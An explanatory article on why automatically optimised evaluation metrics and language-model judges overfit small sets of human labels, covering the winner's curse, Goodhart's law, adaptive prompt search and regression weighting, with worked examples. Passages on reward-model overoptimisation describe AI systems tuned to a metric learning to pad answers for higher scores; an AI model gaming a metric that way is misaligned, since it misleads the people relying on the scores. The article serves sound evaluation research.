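# Overfitting of Automatically Optimised Evaluation Metrics to Their Development Sets

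## What is an automatically optimised evaluation metric, and when has it overfitted?

An evaluation metric is a procedure that scores the output of an AI system. For an arithmetic problem, it can compare the output with the right answer. A travel plan or a clinical note has no single right answer, so the usual standard is ratings from people who read it. Because human rating is slow and expensive, developers look for automatic metrics whose scores come close to people's ratings. An automatically optimised evaluation metric is one found by a program that tries many versions of a metric, compares each with a set of human ratings, or labels, and keeps the version that agrees with them best. The metric has overfitted when part of that agreement comes from chance features of those particular labels, so that it agrees less well with people on new cases.

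The labels are usually few. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that prototypes and research projects often have little user feedback, and that it can arrive too slowly to steer development. Their system, *AutoMetrics*, builds metrics from fewer than 100 ratings. A common substitute for human raters is a judge, a language model prompted with instructions for scoring or comparing outputs. Teams adopt judges to save human labour, but finding out whether a judge is reliable takes more of the same labour, as Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) observe in *Metric Match*. It is therefore tempting to use one small batch of labels both to build the metric and to validate it.

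### What the search can change

The simplest search picks one metric from several that already exist. In *Human Grounded Evaluation of Large Language Models for Optical Network Automation* (2026), human raters and several candidate judges score the same outputs, and the judge whose scores are closest to the human ones does the final scoring. For one of their comparisons, Ryan and colleagues ran up to 48 existing metrics on each task and kept the one that correlated best with the human ratings.

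A search can also mix existing metrics and adjust the weights. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2024), in *MetaMetrics*, rescale every metric to run from 0 to 1, multiply each by a weight and add the results:

score(w) = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + w_N y_N

Here the y's are the rescaled scores of N metrics, and the search looks for the weights w that bring the sum closest to the human ratings. One of the two search methods is Bayesian optimisation. It tries a few sets of weights, fits a statistical model of how agreement with the human ratings depends on the weights, and uses that model to pick the next set, favouring weights that look promising or lie in regions it has barely explored. It repeats this until the weights settle or the budget runs out.

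When the metric is a judge, the search usually changes the text of the judge's prompt, often the rubric, which is the written list of criteria the judge applies. In *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026), a strong language model reads a limited number of labelled records and writes twelve rubrics, six from scratch and six as revisions of the current one. The program puts each rubric into the judge's prompt, scores these twelve prompts and the unchanged one on the same small batch of labelled items, and keeps the best. *PromptOps* also uses GEPA, an optimiser that maintains a population of prompts. A language model reads records of what the judge did and proposes revisions, and GEPA keeps prompts that do well on different subsets of the items. Another optimiser, SIMBA, adds a rule or changes the worked examples at each step.

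Finally, a search can adjust the internal parameters of a trained model. For comparison, Ryan and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT-large, a language model for reading text, to predict the human rating directly. Reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences, also fall into this category, and Ryan and colleagues say such models typically need thousands of labels.

These searches differ in how closely they can fit chance patterns in the labels. Choosing among five judges allows only a limited amount of such fitting, while optimising a prompt allows much more, because a prompt can contain almost any text, including the answers to particular items.

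### Training, dev and test labels

Machine-learning teams divide labels by how they use them. They use training labels to produce candidates. A regression fits its weights to these labels, while a prompt optimiser shows them to a language model or copies them into the prompt. Teams then use dev labels (short for "development"; many authors say "validation") to choose between candidates. They use test labels only after they have chosen a candidate.

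*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) split only 30 labelled outputs into 20 for an optimiser, which places labelled examples in the judge's prompt, and 10 for evaluation. On those 10, the judge's average agreement with the human scores rose from 0.80 to 0.86, on a scale that gives half credit when the judge's score is one step away from the human score.

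Labels can easily change roles. If a developer dislikes the test result and changes the prompt, the test labels have become dev labels, even though no program optimised against them. Ryan and colleagues guarded against this by making all their design decisions on dev data. In the default setting of *PromptOps*, labels change roles by design. Each round of optimisation uses the newest feedback as training labels and the previous round's training labels as dev labels, so labels used in writing the current prompt are also used in choosing the next one.

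Training and dev labels both influence the final metric, so "dev set" here means all the labelled items whose results the search used to propose or choose the metric. "Fresh labels" are human labels that played no part in proposing or choosing it.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose a team has ten product descriptions. A human rater has scored them from 1 to 10, using every score once, and 5 or more counts as a pass. A search over judge prompts has produced a metric that scores from 0 to 100, with a pass mark of 50.

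| Output | Human score | Human verdict | Metric score | Metric verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | pass | 88 | pass |
| B | 9 | pass | 93 | pass |
| C | 8 | pass | 81 | pass |
| D | 7 | pass | 64 | pass |
| E | 6 | pass | 72 | pass |
| F | 5 | pass | 58 | pass |
| G | 4 | fail | 35 | fail |
| H | 3 | fail | 52 | pass |
| I | 2 | fail | 20 | fail |
| J | 1 | fail | 27 | fail |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match. Only H differs, so accuracy is 9/10, or 0.90.

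Some of those matches would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study of how closely judges agree with human raters, gives the formula as κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e), where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. In the table, the human rater passes 60% of the outputs and the metric passes 70%. Two independent raters with those pass rates would both pass an output with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and both fail it with probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so P_e = 0.54. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or 0.78. The correction matters most when one verdict dominates. A metric that passed every output in the table would have an accuracy of 0.60 but a kappa of 0. Scales with more than two grades often call for weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones. A kappa of 1 is not a realistic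 target, because people also disagree with each other. The human raters in *Judge's Verdict* had an average kappa of 0.801 with one another.

Kendall's tau measures agreement in order, not in verdicts. Ten outputs make 45 pairs. The metric and the human rater rank 41 of these pairs the same way and disagree on four (A and B, D and E, G and H, I and J). Tau is the difference divided by the number of pairs, (41 − 4)/45, or 0.82. It runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. Tau doesn't detect scores that are uniformly too high or too low. If every metric score rose by 20 points, tau would stay at 0.82, but G would also pass and accuracy would drop to 0.80.

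All of these figures come from the dev set. The team then labels ten more descriptions. The rater again passes six and the metric seven, but only five descriptions pass both. The verdicts match on seven of the ten, and the metric puts 11 of the 45 pairs in the wrong order.

| Measure | Dev set | Fresh labels | Dev-test gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
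| Kendall's tau | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.31 |

The dev-test gap is agreement on the dev set minus agreement on fresh labels. Its size depends on how agreement is measured, so a gap is hard to interpret without knowing the measure. The measured gap is also only an estimate. With ten fresh items, a gap of 0.20 in accuracy amounts to two outputs, and another ten items might close it. Overfitting refers to the gap that would remain on average over many fresh labels for cases of the same kind. A metric with a real gap can still be useful, because an accuracy of 0.70 on fresh labels may still beat the prompt that the team started with. A metric can also agree equally badly with people on both sets and so have no gap.

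In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) repeatedly revised a judge prompt with DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview to match 540 human labels, and held out another 108. DeepSeek's weighted kappa fell from 0.555 on the tuning labels to 0.350 on the held-out labels. With the same final prompt, Kimi K3 scored 0.712 on the tuning labels and 0.711 on the held-out labels.

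### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart described a problem related to overfitting in a 1975 paper on monetary policy: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The better-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

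Several different mechanisms can produce such a collapse. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four:

- Regressional: an imperfect measure equals the goal plus some noise, so choosing whatever scores highest also selects for noise, which is the source of the winner's curse.
- Extremal: pushing the measure to unusual values leads into territory where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds.
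- Causal: someone intervenes to raise the measure in a way that breaks its connection with the goal.
- Adversarial: other agents, with goals of their own, act on their knowledge of the measure and so spoil it.

The causal kind is perhaps the least obvious. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to rely on length. Selecting answers by its scores then yields longer answers that are no better.

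The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argues that overfitting is an instance of Goodhart's law. A developer cannot train a model directly on the real goal, which is good performance on new cases, so training uses a particular dataset and objective as a stand-in. At first the stand-in and the goal improve together because they are similar. Eventually the similarity no longer helps, and only the stand-in keeps improving. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also treats overfitting as a case of the law. The same argument applies to metrics, where the stand-in is agreement with people on the dev set and the goal is agreement with them on new cases.

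Sohl-Dickstein also proposes a "strong version", in which optimising the stand-in effectively enough makes the goal worse. He acknowledges that the analogy with overfitting is looser here, because overfitting usually means only that the stand-in has improved more than the goal. Whether the goal also declines depends on the errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* studies a simple model in which the measure equals the goal plus a random error. When the errors follow a normal distribution, the law holds only in a very weak form. When very large errors are common enough (formally, when the error has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's), the measure and the goal correlate negatively among the top scores. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that error and goal are independent. Accuracy on a dev set cannot exceed 1, so its errors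 are limited in size, and the case of normally distributed errors seems the better guide for a search that only picks among ready-made metrics. It is less clear which case fits a search that can write answers into a prompt, since its errors are no longer random.

The analogy also suggests collecting more data, but this solves only part of the problem. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) distinguish estimation error, which arises because a dataset is a finite sample, from misspecification, which arises because the objective differs from what the developer intended. More representative data reduces estimation error but not misspecification. For example, if raters reward a confident tone, collecting more of their labels gives a more precise estimate of that preference without correcting it.

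Dev labels do not change when a search consults them, whereas Goodhart had in mind an economy that responds to policy. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) addresses this difference. In its model, a statistician fits a prediction rule to honest data and publishes the rule, and later applicants alter their own data, at some cost, to get a better prediction. Suppose the statistician uses ridge regression, which caps the sum of the squared coefficients at some value t, and the cost of altering data rises with the square of the alteration, at a rate c. Every prediction is then too high by t/c. Hennessy and Goodhart call this excess "Goodhart bias", and it adds to ordinary prediction error, which includes overfitting. Collecting more honest data does not stop the gaming. A tighter cap reduces the bias and is also a standard guard against overfitting, so the two problems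 share a partial remedy despite their different causes.

### Pressure on the metric and pressure on the systems

While a team is building an optimised metric, a search adjusts the metric to match the dev labels. Once the metric is finished, developers may tune their systems to score well on it. Researchers have used the optimiser GEPA for both purposes. Kleinkop and colleagues used it to rewrite a judge's prompt, and Ryan and colleagues used it to rewrite an airline-service agent, with scores from their own induced metric as the target.

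More labels help reduce a metric's overfitting to its development set, provided they are representative, because chance patterns average out as the number of labels grows. They may not help once someone tunes a system to score well on the metric. Suppose a metric is built on so many labels that it has no dev-test gap, but it relies partly on length because longer answers really were better among the outputs people rated. It will agree with new labels on similar outputs. However, a system tuned to raise its score can still learn to pad its answers, and the metric will then no longer agree with people's ratings. A badly overfitted metric can also mislead people without any system being tuned to it, for example when it is used only in a monthly report.

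A team can detect a metric that fits its dev set too closely by collecting fresh labels on the kind of output it already has. Checking whether the metric still works once systems are tuned to it requires people to rate the tuned systems' outputs, which do not exist yet when the team builds the metric.

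## Why does the best metric on a small dev set look better than it is?

Suppose a judge would match the human verdict on 80% of all the outputs it might ever score. On a dev set of 50 labelled outputs, it will seldom match exactly 40. One batch of 50 happens to contain more easy cases and gives 43 matches, and another gives 37. Each observed accuracy is the true accuracy plus noise, and the noise averages out to zero over many batches. Its typical size is the standard error:

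standard error = √(p(1 − p)/m)

Here p is the true accuracy and m is the number of labels. With p = 0.80 and m = 50, the standard error is 0.057, or almost three labels out of 50.

A team that scores only one judge gets a noisy but unbiased estimate of that judge's quality. When the team scores twenty judges and keeps the one with the highest score, it selects for both quality and favourable noise, because either can raise a dev score. The winner's score is therefore too high on average. This bias, known as the winner's curse, arises even though each of the twenty scores was an unbiased estimate before the team chose among them.

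Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish two versions of it. The winning score can exceed the true score of the best candidate, and it can exceed the true score of the candidate that actually won. The second excess is at least as large as the first, because the winner may not be the best candidate. When all the candidates are equally good, the two versions coincide, and everything by which the winning score exceeds the common true score is luck. If the candidates' errors are also independent and roughly normal, the average excess is

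bias ≈ √(p(1 − p)/m) × d(N)

where d(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. The table gives the bias for candidates with a true accuracy of 0.80. The values of d(N) up to 50 follow from figures in Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*.

| Independent candidates, N | d(N) | Bias with 50 labels | Bias with 200 labels |
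|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.048 | 0.024 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.087 | 0.044 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.106 | 0.053 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.127 | 0.064 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.142 | 0.071 |

With 20 judges and 50 labels, the expected winning score is 0.80 + 0.106, or about 0.91. The team would report 0.91 for a judge that will score about 0.80 on fresh labels. The first few judges add most of the inflation. Going from one judge to three adds 0.048, while going from 50 judges to 100 adds only 0.015.

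The normal curve gives a slight overestimate here, because accuracy cannot exceed 1 and so chance can raise it less than it can lower it. An exact binomial calculation gives 0.90. The overestimate grows as candidates approach a perfect score. Viakhirev and colleagues tested three pools of eight classifiers, all more than 95% accurate, on eight items per classifier. The normal model predicted an excess of 7.6 to 7.9 percentage points, but the measured excess was 2.1 to 2.4.

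De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, derive the bias in the best score when all models are scored on the same validation set. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of labels, so halving it takes four times as many labels. They also prove that the bias is largest when the candidates are equally good. If one candidate is truly better than the rest, luck has less influence on which one wins.

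### Candidates that make the same mistakes

Judges in one pool rarely make independent errors. They may share an underlying language model, and their prompts may differ by only a sentence. If the dev set happens to contain many easy cases, all twenty scores rise together, and no judge gains on the others. Only the part of the noise that differs between candidates can decide who wins. If every pair of candidates has errors with correlation ρ, the bias becomes

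bias ≈ √(p(1 − p)/m) × √(1 − ρ) × d(N)

Twenty judges whose errors correlate at about 0.79 have the same bias as three independent judges, so their effective number of candidates is three. In the example, this correlation lowers the expected winning score from 0.91 to 0.85.

Viakhirev and colleagues measured this bias with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model. They ran it in eight configurations, combining two sampling temperatures, prompts with and without worked examples, and prompts with and without step-by-step reasoning. They drew 64 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, picked the configuration with the highest score, and repeated this 20,000 times. The winning score exceeded the best configuration's true accuracy by 3.09 points, and the winner's true accuracy was on average 0.44 points below the best configuration's. The bias could have been as high as 8.9 points if the configurations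 had been equally good and their errors independent. Shared noise alone would have reduced it to 5.15 points, and differences in true accuracy reduced it further.

The benefit depends on scoring every candidate on the same items. When Viakhirev and colleagues divided the 64 questions into eight sets of eight, one for each configuration, the excess rose from 3.09 to 18.87 points. A team with 50 labels should therefore use all 50 for every judge.

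Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, found a similar reduction in their own software, which searches automatically for a predictive model. An early version had picked its models by their test scores. In a corrected run, they recorded both the best test score among the candidates and the test score of the candidate that a separate validation set would have chosen. At the largest search size, the two differed by 0.27 percentage points on average, compared with a predicted 1.30. The prediction used √(2 ln N), a common approximation of d(N) that overestimates it (2.72 instead of 2.16 for 40 draws), and assumed 40 candidates when the median search tried 16. Correcting both would lower the prediction to about 0.85. Shared test rows probably explain much of the remaining gap, though the measured figure also compares the winner with a well-chosen candidate rather than an average one. Choosing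 by test score made no difference on two thirds of the datasets, but added 3.25 points on one.

### A measurement on prompt selection

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection*, an August 2026 preprint, measures the winner's curse when the candidates are prompts. The prompts classify text rather than judge it, but the arithmetic is the same for a judge that gives pass or fail verdicts. The study uses three tasks: classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), whether a sentence is subjective (Subj), and the topic of a news story (AG News). Four tables, built from combinations of these tasks and two small language models, record which prompts answered which items correctly, so an experimenter can repeat the selection many times without running the model again. The study varied the number of candidates from 1 to 100 and dev items from 20 to 200.

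The bias grew with the number of candidates and shrank roughly as 1/√m, where m is the number of items. On Subj, it reached 8.8 percentage points with 100 candidates and 100 items. Two separate methods gave an effective number of candidates of only about 1.5 to 3.5 for pools of 105 to 111 prompts.

These figures are inconsistent under the simple formula. With 100 items, the standard error is at most 0.05, its value when accuracy is 0.50. The expected maximum of 3.5 independent draws is about 0.95 standard errors above the mean, so the bias should be below 0.05. A bias of 0.088 needs at least 16 independent draws. The preprint also presents correlation between candidates as a reason why the bias is larger than for independent candidates, but correlation reduces the effective number of draws, which makes the bias smaller.

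One of the two methods, the participation ratio, may explain part of the mismatch. It is computed from the correlations between candidates and counts how many unrelated patterns account for most of the variation in their results. If 100 candidates all have errors that correlate at 0.53, the ratio is about 3.5, because one shared pattern dominates. But that pattern cancels when the candidates are compared, and the remaining errors still give 100 separate chances of a lucky score. The formula for correlated candidates then gives a bias of up to 0.05 × √0.47 × 2.51, or 0.086, close to the reported figure. So a ratio of 3.5 is compatible with a large bias, but it is not the right value for N in d(N).

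The other method infers the number of draws from the observed selection gap, so it should have given a number near 16 for this case. It could have given a lower number if it averaged over milder cases, or if it measured the gap against the whole spread of scores instead of the noise alone. Until this discrepancy is explained, the 0.088 is more useful for planning because it was measured directly. It is about 30% below the 0.125 that 100 independent candidates could produce, while an effective number of 3.5 implies a much larger reduction. By the same reasoning, 0.85 is an optimistic answer for the twenty judges in the example.

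The preprint also compares prompts by origin. The effective number was 2% to 4% of the actual number for prompts written by a language model, and 14% to 24% for hand-written prompts and for paraphrases and mutations of existing ones. This suggests that a language model asked for many prompts produces near-duplicates. But the difference could also come from group size. The effective number cannot fall below one, so a group of seven prompts has a ratio of at least 14% no matter how similar they are.

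### Estimating the winner's true agreement

The bias is an average over many searches, whereas a team has one winner with one score and wants to know how good it probably is. Suppose the true accuracies in the pool follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and the noise is normal with standard error s. Then

expected true score = μ + τ²/(τ² + s²) × (observed score − μ)

The fraction is the share of the variance in dev scores that comes from real differences between candidates. The formula multiplies the winner's lead over the average by this fraction, and statisticians call this shrinkage because it reduces the lead. Psychometricians call it Kelley's formula and use it to estimate a pupil's true ability from one test score.

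Suppose the twenty judges average 0.80 and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.03. With 50 labels, the standard error s is 0.057, and the fraction of a judge's lead over the average that we expect to be real is 0.22. A winner that scored 0.91 then has an expected true accuracy of 0.80 + 0.22 × 0.11, or about 0.82. With 200 labels, the fraction would be 0.53. The fraction doesn't depend on the number of candidates, but a larger pool tends to produce a higher winning score, so the same proportional correction subtracts more from it.

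A team can estimate μ from the average dev score of the pool, and τ² from the variance of those scores minus s². If candidates share part of their noise, the correct amount to subtract is only s²(1 − ρ). The shared noise stays in the estimate of μ, so an easy dev set still makes every estimate too high. Twenty scores are too few to estimate τ² well. The estimate may come out negative, in which case the data provide no evidence that any judge is better than another. The normal distribution may also not suit the pool. If one judge is truly excellent and the other nineteen are poor, the formula lowers the excellent judge's estimate too much.

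The same assumptions help in choosing between trying more candidates and using more items. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* recommends devoting almost all of a fixed budget of N × m evaluations to items when a task is near its accuracy ceiling, and trying more candidates when there is real room to improve. The table compares two ways to divide 2,000 evaluations, for independent candidates with a mean accuracy of 0.80. The gain is how far the winner's true accuracy exceeds the pool average, and the excess is how far its dev score exceeds its true accuracy.

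| Standard deviation of true accuracy | Gain, 40 candidates on 50 items | Gain, 10 candidates on 200 items | Excess, 40 on 50 | Excess, 10 on 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.120 | 0.041 |
| 0.03 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.108 | 0.030 |
| 0.06 | 0.094 | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.019 |

The wider search finds a better judge only in the bottom row, where the candidates really differ, which agrees with the preprint's advice. But it gives the team a much more misleading score in every row. Teams that build metrics also face a different trade-off from the one in the preprint. They can reuse each human label for every candidate, so labels limit m while compute limits N. Adding a candidate takes little compute, but adding a label takes a person's time, so teams are tempted to keep adding candidates.

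A small dev set can also put the wrong metric in first place. *The Leaderboard Lottery* examined rankings of language models, using data calibrated to a public leaderboard. When it resampled the test prompts, the top-ranked model was truly the best between 0% and 58% of the time, depending on the benchmark. If the leading candidates are nearly equal, choosing the wrong one does little harm. The inflated score is then the greater problem, because the team may rely on it to decide whether the metric is good enough to use.

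### Searches that learn from earlier scores

The formulas so far apply when the team fixes the list of candidates before seeing any scores. Most prompt optimisers keep revising their best candidates and scoring the revisions on the same items. This adaptive search can fit the dev labels much more closely than choosing from a fixed list with the same number of candidates.

As an extreme case, suppose a dev set has 50 pass or fail labels and 100 judges decide by coin toss, so that each has a true accuracy of 0.50. The best of the 100 will score about 0.68 on the dev set. Now suppose a search uses all 100 scores to reverse the verdicts of every judge that scored below one half, then takes a majority vote of the 100 judges on each output. After the reversals, the judges agree with the labels on about 56% of the dev items on average. The vote combines these small advantages into an accuracy of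 about 0.87 on the dev set, but its accuracy on fresh labels is still 0.50. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack of this kind on competition leaderboards.

The vote does so well because each score reveals a little about the labels, and the search accumulates this information. The final metric was not among the 100 candidates, so d(100) does not measure its bias. The relevant pool is every metric the search could have reached. An optimiser that writes twelve revisions of a prompt, keeps the best and repeats this for ten rounds scores only 120 prompts, but it could have followed any of 12¹⁰ paths, or about 62 billion. Many of these paths lead to nearly identical prompts, so the effective number is far smaller, but it cannot be determined from the number of prompts scored.

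It is less clear how much real searches exploit this. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, found that the winner's score from adaptive tuning can be optimistic enough to change conclusions about what to deploy. By contrast, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* reports a live search with EvoPromptGA, a genetic algorithm that combines and mutates prompts, in which adaptation added no detectable bias. On all three tasks, random draws from the stored tables, with the same numbers of candidates and items, reproduced the live search's bias to within a 90% prediction band. This is a mild test, because a genetic algorithm receives only one total score per prompt and changes prompts with little guidance. An optimiser that reads individual dev items with their labels gets much more information from each round.

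### Older versions of the problem

Psychologists ran into this problem when they built tests by trying many questions and keeping those that best predicted an outcome, such as graduating from college. They then measured how well the finished test predicted that outcome, often in the same group of people. In "Validity, Reliability, and Baloney" (1950), the psychometrician Edward Cureton tried this procedure on random outcome data. *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies"* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) recounts that the resulting test had a high validity coefficient, although it could not predict anything. Cureton said that "Baloney!" was the only clear interpretation of such coefficients, and rejected the usual advice to interpret them with caution.

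Suppose 30 people answer 100 questions by tossing a coin, and a psychologist keeps the ten questions whose answers correlate best with the people's college grades. By luck alone, each of the ten will correlate with grades at about 0.3. The answers to these questions have little in common except their link to grades, so adding them up strengthens that link, and the ten-question test correlates with grades at about 0.7. In a new group, the expected correlation is zero. The coin-toss judges gained from a majority vote in the same way, and a regression that weights many metrics can similarly produce spurious weights.

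Gelman (2009), in *A longstanding principle in statistics*, cites Cureton's paper as an example of how often psychometricians discover things before other fields do. Vul and colleagues had found the same error in brain imaging. Researchers searched thousands of small brain regions for those whose activity correlated best with a personality trait, then reported the correlation in only those regions. In one case that others had reanalysed, the correlation fell from about 0.81 to about 0.56 when they used different data to select the regions and to measure the correlation. The share of variance explained fell from 66% to 31%, but the relationship did not disappear. The brain imaging case is probably a closer parallel to a metric search than Cureton's, because his data contained no real relationship, whereas most pools of judges contain some good ones.

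The standard machine learning reference is Cawley and Talbot (2010), *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They showed that choosing a model's settings by validation score can overfit the validation data, just as training can overfit the training data. The effect was often as large as the differences between the learning algorithms being compared. Overfitting can distort the reported score, and it can also lead to a worse choice, because the search may select inferior settings that happened to score well. They therefore argued that low variance is at least as important in a selection criterion as being unbiased. A metric's accuracy on 50 randomly sampled labels is unbiased before selection, but its variance is high.

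### Why heavily reused test sets have held up

Some large studies found much less overfitting than these arguments might suggest. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks on which researchers had compared models for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But models that did better on the old test sets also did better on the new ones, by an even larger margin. If researchers had been overfitting to the old test sets, the later gains should have shrunk or vanished on the new images. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) examined more than a hundred competitions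 on the platform Kaggle, where entrants see their scores on one part of the test data while another part decides the final ranking. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the first part.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation for why a test set can be reused for more comparisons than a calculation for independent models allows. ImageNet models agree in their predictions much more than their accuracies alone would imply, and so do models from large automatic searches. When models are similar, a search has fewer distinct chances to find one that scores well by luck.

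The size of the test set matters at least as much. Researchers usually compare ImageNet models on 50,000 images, where a model with 75% accuracy has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. Even if they picked the best of 1,000 equally good and fully independent models, its measured accuracy would exceed its true accuracy by only about 0.6 points. Picking the best of three independent judges on 50 labels produces a bias of 4.8 points, about eight times as large. The benchmark results are therefore a poor guide to the bias on a dev set of 50 labels.

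Similarity among candidates also protects against overfitting on a small dev set, as the experiments with shared items showed, but a prompt optimiser can lose that protection. The image researchers trained their models on separate data and used the test set mainly to compare results, but a prompt optimiser may read the dev items and write what it finds into the prompt. Two prompts can then agree on almost every possible output but differ on exactly the few that determine which prompt is selected.

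## What goes wrong when many metrics are weighted by regression on a few dozen labels?

A regression that combines several metrics can add up many small chance correlations with the labels, as Cureton's test-building procedure did. Ryan and colleagues' AutoMetrics combines metrics by regression. They tested it on five datasets, and the two smallest supplied only 37 and 57 training labels.

### The four steps of AutoMetrics

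AutoMetrics first creates new metrics. A language model reads some outputs that people rated highly and some they rated poorly, and lists differences between the two groups. By default, ten of these differences become judges that each score an output from 1 to 5 on a single criterion. Another five judges get a fuller rubric that describes what each score means. AutoMetrics also builds a judge with rated examples in its prompt, and another whose prompt comes from the optimiser MIPROv2.

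The second step combines these 17 judges with a bank of 48 existing metrics, which range from BLEU, which counts the word sequences that an output shares with a reference text, to large reward models. Running them all would be expensive, so AutoMetrics draws up a shortlist. A text-search model called ColBERT compares a short document about each metric with a description of the task, and a language model then picks the final candidates, 30 by default. The shortlisting doesn't use the ratings, so it adds no overfitting to them. But it may not remove many metrics, because 29 of the 48 existing ones need a reference text, and four of the five datasets have none. For those four, 19 existing metrics and the 17 generated judges remain, so a shortlist of 30 excludes only six.

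In the third step, AutoMetrics scores the training outputs with every candidate, rescales each metric's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and fits a partial least squares (PLS) regression. In its simplest form, PLS looks for the weights that maximise the squared covariance between the mixed score and the human labels:

w* = arg max cov(Xw, y)², where w has length 1

Here X is the table of rescaled scores, with a row for each output and a column for each metric, and y is the list of human labels. The mixed score is t = Xw*. A one-variable regression then converts it into a predicted rating, ŷ = βt, with β = tᵀy / tᵀt. AutoMetrics first fits PLS to all the candidate metrics and keeps those with the largest absolute weights (five by default). It then fits PLS again to the metrics it kept, and drops any generated metric whose weight is negative.

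The fourth step produces a report that lists the chosen metrics, their weights and their correlations with the human labels. The report includes a warning if the recommended metric's correlation with human ratings is not statistically significant (p > 0.05).

### How the regression sets the weights

The maximisation has a simple solution. The covariance of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the covariances, and for weights of a fixed total length this sum is largest when each weight is proportional to its own covariance. Since all the metrics have the same standard deviation, the weight of metric j is

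w_j = r_j / √(r₁² + … + r_d²)

where r_j is that metric's correlation with the training labels and d is the number of metrics. The two-stage procedure therefore picks the five metrics that individually correlate best with the labels, and averages them in proportion to those correlations. The second fit rescales the five weights but leaves their ratios unchanged.

Ordinary regression would also account for correlations between the metrics, but it overfits when labels are scarce. With 37 labels and 30 metrics unrelated to them, it explains on average 30/36 of the variance in the labels, or 83%, by chance. Ryan and colleagues chose PLS because their metrics may outnumber the labels and often overlap. PLS is more stable because it ignores the overlap, so near-duplicates each receive full weight. In one travel-planning run, the two heaviest metrics were a rubric for "cultural and local integration"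 and a criterion for "cultural and local experiences", so the final score counted much the same quality twice.

The rule about negative weights relies on information beyond the labels, because the language model writes each criterion so that a higher score should mean a better output. A negative weight on such a criterion means that people gave lower ratings to the outputs that scored higher, which is more likely to be due to chance in a small sample than to a real preference. Ryan and colleagues keep negative weights on existing metrics, because a higher value on a metric such as length can mean a less concise output.

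The rule removes only about half of the metrics that correlate with the labels by chance. A generated metric unrelated to quality is as likely to correlate positively as negatively, and the rule keeps the positive ones. In the run that produced a metric for the airline-service agent, two of the five selected metrics had negative weights. Five unrelated metrics would have two or three negative weights on average, so the three that remained also needed checking.

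### Chance correlations with 30 candidates

If a metric is unrelated to quality, its correlation with m labels varies around zero with a standard error of about 1/√(m − 1). For 37 labels, this is about 0.17. The highest of 30 independent correlations is on average 2.04 standard errors above zero, so the best of 30 useless metrics will correlate with the labels at about 0.34. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of labels, and for the 17 generated judges alone. The last column converts the figure for 30 metrics to Kendall's tau, assuming no ratings are tied.

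| Training labels | Best of 17 unrelated metrics | Best of 30 | Best of 30, as Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 57 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 80 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| 160 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 640 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The real figures are probably lower, because the metrics overlap. But AutoMetrics ranks candidates by the size of their weights and ignores the sign, so chance correlations in either direction count. Among 30 metrics unrelated to the labels or to each other, the strongest such correlation is about 0.38, and combining metrics raises it further. If AutoMetrics kept the five strongest, their weighted average would correlate with the 37 training labels at about 0.58, while its expected correlation with fresh labels would be zero.

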